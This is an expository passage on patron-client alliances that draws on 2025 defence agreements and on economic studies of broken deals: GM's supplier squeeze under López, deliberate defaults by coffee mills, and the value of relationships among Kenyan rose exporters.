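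Allies also signed agreements with each other. France and Poland promised mutual military assistance in May 2025, and Britain and Germany did the same in July. That month Britain and France, Europe's only nuclear powers apart from Russia, agreed to coordinate their arsenals more closely. These agreements resemble the extra treaties that Narang and LeVeck found among states with unreliable partners. None of the signatories left NATO, and both promises of assistance add to its members' existing obligations to each other.

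European governments kept buying from the United States too. Denmark ordered 16 more F-35s in October 2025, during the dispute over Greenland, and Britain decided to buy a dozen that could carry American nuclear bombs. The United States had previously donated weapons to Ukraine, but from the summer of 2025 European allies and Canada began paying for American weapons sent there. This is one of the clearest transfers from clients to the patron in the period, and Russia's war made it hard for the allies to refuse.

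In November 2025 South Korea agreed to raise defence spending to 3.5 percent of GDP and to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030. In return, it obtained American approval for its plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and support for a process that could lead to it enriching uranium for civilian use. In the 1970s the United States had used its protection as leverage to stop South Korea from developing nuclear weapons, which would have made it less dependent. The technology allowed in 2025 would make such weapons quicker to build, although South Korea remains bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

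American officials have long wanted allies to pay more without becoming independent, but Blankenship doubts that this is possible. The United States offers protection in exchange for bases, support for sanctions, dollar reserves and arms sales, so an ally that needs less protection has less reason to provide them. In 2000 the American defence secretary, William Cohen, warned that a separate European bloc could make NATO "a relic of the past". Trump's first administration threatened to restrict European arms firms' access to the American market when the EU favoured its own suppliers.

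So far the United States has made most of its gains while its clients' alternatives have barely begun to appear. Europe still lacks much of what it would need to fight without American help. But a navy that orders a frigate also commits to decades of parts, training and upgrades from the same supplier. Norway expects its first British frigate around the end of the decade and will still be buying parts for it long after Trump has left office.

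## Contracts between firms: what breaking a deal gains and costs

Firms record prices, so economists can sometimes compare the money a company gains by breaking a deal with the money it loses when its partner stops trusting it. The best-known case is General Motors (GM), which bought so many parts that it could treat its suppliers much as a patron treats its clients.

### General Motors and its suppliers

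GM lost nearly $5 billion on its North American operations in 1991. In May 1992, Jack Smith, the executive in charge of the recovery, brought José Ignacio López from GM's European business to run purchasing in Detroit. López had a free hand over about $30 billion a year in spending, according to The Independent.

López merged GM's 27 purchasing departments into one. He then tore up contracts and made suppliers bid against each other repeatedly until he had the lowest price. WardsAuto, a trade publication, reported a common complaint among suppliers: "A deal is never a deal." Helper and Henderson (2014) add that he shared parts of suppliers' designs with their rivals, although the suppliers had expected GM to keep them confidential. This was hold-up on a large scale, because a supplier that had equipped a factory to make parts for GM's cars could not easily sell those parts to anyone else.

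The Los Angeles Times (1993) put the savings at as much as $2 billion, and The Independent gave a similar figure. Supply Chain Digest reported $1.1 billion in López's first year and said GM expected another $2.4 billion in 1993. GM's operating profit for 1992 was $92 million, so it would probably have made a loss without these savings.

Some of this money did not come from broken promises. López also sent engineers into suppliers' factories to remove waste, and productivity there rose by 50 percent or more in some cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charismatic GM Executive Calls It Quits* (1993). GM was also cutting its own costs. It went from a loss of $4.8 billion in 1991 to a profit of $6.8 billion in 1995, after a reorganisation that reduced its central management by 90 percent, according to MIT News' *GM chief cites strategies*. Nobody has separated what GM gained by reopening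 contracts from what it gained by running its business better.

GM quickly lost its suppliers' trust. In a 1989 survey, it scored best of the three big Detroit carmakers on questions such as whether suppliers expected it to help them before switching to a cheaper rival. By 1993 suppliers felt they could not trust GM, and many refused to bid for its contracts. GM was still trying to repair its reputation in 2005, when its purchasing chief, Bo Andersson, told Automotive News that angry suppliers had grabbed his tie.

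Whether GM lost access to its suppliers' best technology is harder to establish. Harold Kutner, who took over GM's purchasing in 1994, told Gardner and Murphy of WardsAuto that suppliers were not hiding it from the company. But a study of American suppliers that sold to both Toyota and a Detroit carmaker found that between 1990 and 1996 they cut defects by 50 percent for Toyota and by only 26 percent for their largest American customer. That customer was not always GM, but the gap suggests that suppliers put more effort into the relationship they trusted.

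By a rough calculation, such losses could easily outweigh the savings. In 2000 GM's cars sold for about $3,000 less than comparable Toyotas and Hondas. If these losses accounted for a third of that gap, they would come to $2 billion a year on two million cars, as much as López reportedly saved. Purchased parts made up 70 percent of GM's costs, so its suppliers' work must explain some of the gap, but nobody knows how much. GM's cars already had a poor reputation before López arrived, and the company's American market share had been falling since about 1980.

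Helper and Henderson point out that treating suppliers as replaceable was once profitable. Until Japanese competition grew, GM and its few rivals earned unusually high profits, and having six or eight suppliers for each part kept any of them from demanding a share. Toyota also pushed its suppliers hard and ordered less from those that missed its targets, but a supplier that made an honest effort could expect a reasonable return and a continuing relationship, so it had reason to invest in its own designers. GM's policy became expensive once customers could buy cars from a company that got more out of its suppliers. A patron without a serious rival may similarly exploit its clients for years before it notices any harm to itself.

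Toyota showed how a firm can earn a reputation for keeping promises. It had promised not to lay off workers at a California factory it ran jointly with GM. When the plant was using less than 65 percent of its capacity in 1987 and 1988, Toyota sent the workers to training classes instead of dismissing them. Union officials then began suggesting ways to cut costs. GM, by contrast, asked suppliers in 1984 to move into its Buick City complex in Michigan without guaranteeing them future orders. Moving was expensive, and the suppliers were reluctant, much as a client is reluctant to disband its forces when its patron might reopen the deal.

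López resigned in March 1993 to join Volkswagen, after only ten months in Detroit, so he did not have to deal with the consequences. Leaders of states also leave office, and one who expects to leave soon may break a deal even if doing so would hurt the country in the long run.

### Coffee mills that find a better price

GM was losing money in 1991, so suppliers could not be sure whether it was squeezing them because it had to or because it could. The same doubt applies to most broken deals. In *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, Blouin and Macchiavello found a way to separate the two explanations.

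Coffee mills buy ripe cherries from farmers during the harvest, process them and sell the beans abroad. Before the harvest, a mill promises to deliver a set amount to a foreign buyer on a set date, and a lender advances money against that contract. Some contracts fix the price at the start, while others tie it to the New York coffee market on the delivery date. Courts almost never enforce either kind of contract.

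Suppose a mill has promised to deliver 100,000 pounds at a fixed price of $1.50 a pound, and the market price is $2.10 when delivery is due. The mill can earn an extra $60,000 by selling to somebody else. It will keep its promise only if it values its future dealings with the buyer and the lender at more than that. If the contract price follows the market, the mill gains nothing by switching.

Blouin and Macchiavello studied 967 loans that one lender made to 272 mills in 24 countries. For each contract, they compared the market price at delivery with the price that futures markets had predicted at signing. When the price was 10 percent higher than predicted, defaults on fixed-price contracts rose by about 3 percentage points. Defaults did not clearly change on contracts whose price followed the market.

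A mill with a fixed-price contract might still default out of necessity when the world price rises, because it must also pay farmers more. Blouin and Macchiavello therefore looked at deliveries due after the harvest, when mills had already bought and paid for their coffee, so a price rise could only make them richer. About 0.5 percent of fixed-price deliveries due in the week before a sudden price jump ended in default, compared with about 12 percent of those due in the week after. This comparison used only 70 contracts, but longer periods before and after the jump gave similar results.

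They concluded that between 42 and 59 percent of defaults on fixed-price contracts were deliberate. The higher figure comes from comparing default rates across all fixed-price contracts, which were 14.5 percent when the price was higher than predicted and 6.8 percent otherwise. The difference of 7.7 points is 59 percent of the overall default rate of 13 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the mills that defaulted when the price was higher than predicted may have been struggling with higher costs. The lower figure uses only the price jumps after the harvest. Both estimates are indirect, because the lender's records showed late or missing loan payments and not whether the coffee had arrived.

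Mills that defaulted were less likely to get another loan from the same lender, especially if they defaulted after a price rise. Yet almost all of them were still in business years later, because they could sell to other buyers after losing one lender and one customer. Blouin and Macchiavello do not claim that defaulting was profitable overall, since a manager might have defaulted out of greed or taken the money at the owners' expense.

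Some mills asked for a higher price instead of breaking the contract. One buyer told the researchers that he usually agreed, because he could hardly enforce the contract and refusing might mean losing a supplier. Farrell and Maskin expected this kind of renegotiation, although buyers saw such requests as a sign of an unreliable supplier.

Defaults also hurt the mills that keep their promises. Buyers offer fixed prices mainly to mills they trust, and lenders lend less when they fear a default. A price that follows the market helps a mill commit to a deal, but leaves it exposed if prices fall. Blouin and Macchiavello estimated that the average mill loses 15.8 percent of its potential output because nobody can enforce its contracts.

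They also estimated how much a mill's future dealings with its buyer and lender must be worth to explain its interest rate and type of contract. The median was 44 percent of the contract's value and the average was 158 percent, since a few relationships were worth far more than the rest. But the calculation assumes that a defaulting mill keeps the borrowed money, and nearly all defaulting mills eventually repaid it. Loans covered 40 to 70 percent of a contract's value, so subtracting them from the estimate would leave little or nothing for the median mill.

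### What a relationship is worth, measured in roses

Data on Kenyan rose exporters provide a more direct estimate. Exporters can sell at the Dutch flower auctions, where the price changes constantly, or directly to foreign wholesalers at a price that usually stays the same all season. Roses spoil quickly, so no court could tell whether a late or wilted shipment was the exporter's fault. A wholesaler could take the roses and refuse to pay, and an exporter could auction roses it had promised to a wholesaler.

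Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, inferred how much exporters and wholesalers valued their future trade from what each could have gained by breaking a deal but didn't. Suppose an exporter has promised a wholesaler 100,000 roses for Valentine's Day at 11 cents each, and the auction price that week is 18 cents. The exporter could gain €7,000 by selling the roses at auction instead, and the wholesaler could gain €11,000 by not paying. If both keep the deal, their future trade must be worth at least €18,000 to them together. If they normally trade 50,000 roses a week, that is more than three weeks of ordinary sales.

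The largest temptation that partners resisted gives only a minimum value for their relationship, because they might have resisted a larger one too. Across the relationships Macchiavello and Morjaria studied, this minimum averaged 384 percent of a normal week's sales, and the exporter's part averaged 161 percent. They then tested whether the true value was much higher, in which case partners could have traded just as many roses in weeks when the auction price was unexpectedly high. Instead, when the price was 10 percent higher, partners traded about 9 percent fewer roses, which kept the total temptation about the same. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that partners promised each other only as much as they could trust each other to deliver.

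The estimated value of a relationship also rose by about 50 percent with each doubling of the number of past shipments. This increase fits the reputation models better than the simplest repeated games, in which partners could trade at the full level from the start. In the reputation models, wholesalers need time to learn whether an exporter is reliable.

### Which buyers to serve in a crisis

After Kenya's disputed presidential election in December 2007, ethnic violence broke out in some rose-growing regions. Exporters there reported that, on average, half their workers were missing. None of the 74 exporters in Macchiavello and Morjaria's survey had expected the violence. Exporters in the affected regions could not fill all their orders, so they had to choose which buyers to let down.

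Most of them put their direct buyers first. Exporters in the affected regions cut their auction sales by about 50 percent but their direct sales by only about 16 percent. The auctions were paying more than most direct buyers at the time, and direct buyers did not raise their prices, so exporters gave up money to protect these relationships. The pattern also holds when comparing auction and direct sales within the same firm, so it doesn't just reflect better management at firms with direct buyers. Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2021), in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry*, found that larger firms and those with direct contracts abroad also lost less production and fewer workers.

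Among direct buyers, exporters delivered more reliably during the violence to those with more past shipments, up to about 500, and less reliably beyond that. Macchiavello and Morjaria argue that a new relationship is not yet worth much effort, while a buyer of many years already trusts the exporter and will blame a missed delivery on the violence, so exporters worked hardest for buyers who were still forming an opinion of them. A patron that is short of troops may similarly neglect its most loyal client, because that client is least likely to think worse of it.

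Some exporters still lost customers because of the violence. In the affected regions, 16 of 94 relationships did not survive into the next season, compared with 8 of 95 elsewhere, and relationships with more reliable deliveries were more likely to survive.

### How firms differ from states

Courts play a limited role in these cases. Coffee mills and rose exporters rely on future trade almost as much as allied states do. GM's suppliers could sue over a broken contract, but American carmakers' contracts usually lasted a year, and a court would not compensate a supplier if GM chose someone else the following year.

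The larger difference between firms and states is in their outside options. A coffee mill can check the newspaper to see what its outside option is worth, and a rose exporter can send flowers to the auction the next morning. Few states can replace a protector at all, and none can do it overnight. GM's suppliers, whose factories were built around one customer, were more like dependent client states. GM got its savings from them within months, but the harm to GM took years to appear.

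A firm can fail without its factories or workers disappearing. In 2005 GM was dealing with several large suppliers in Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a bankrupt company keep operating while it settles its debts, and GM itself went bankrupt in 2009. The owners of a bankrupt firm can lose their whole investment, but they keep their homes and their country, so a supplier can risk refusing GM's terms. Evidence from firms, like the laboratory experiments, therefore probably overstates how readily a client state would punish its patron.

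Researchers could in principle apply the rose calculation to alliances, since an alliance is worth at least as much to a patron as the largest gain it has passed up by keeping its word. But they would have to estimate that gain themselves, and they would rarely know whether the patron had seriously considered taking it.
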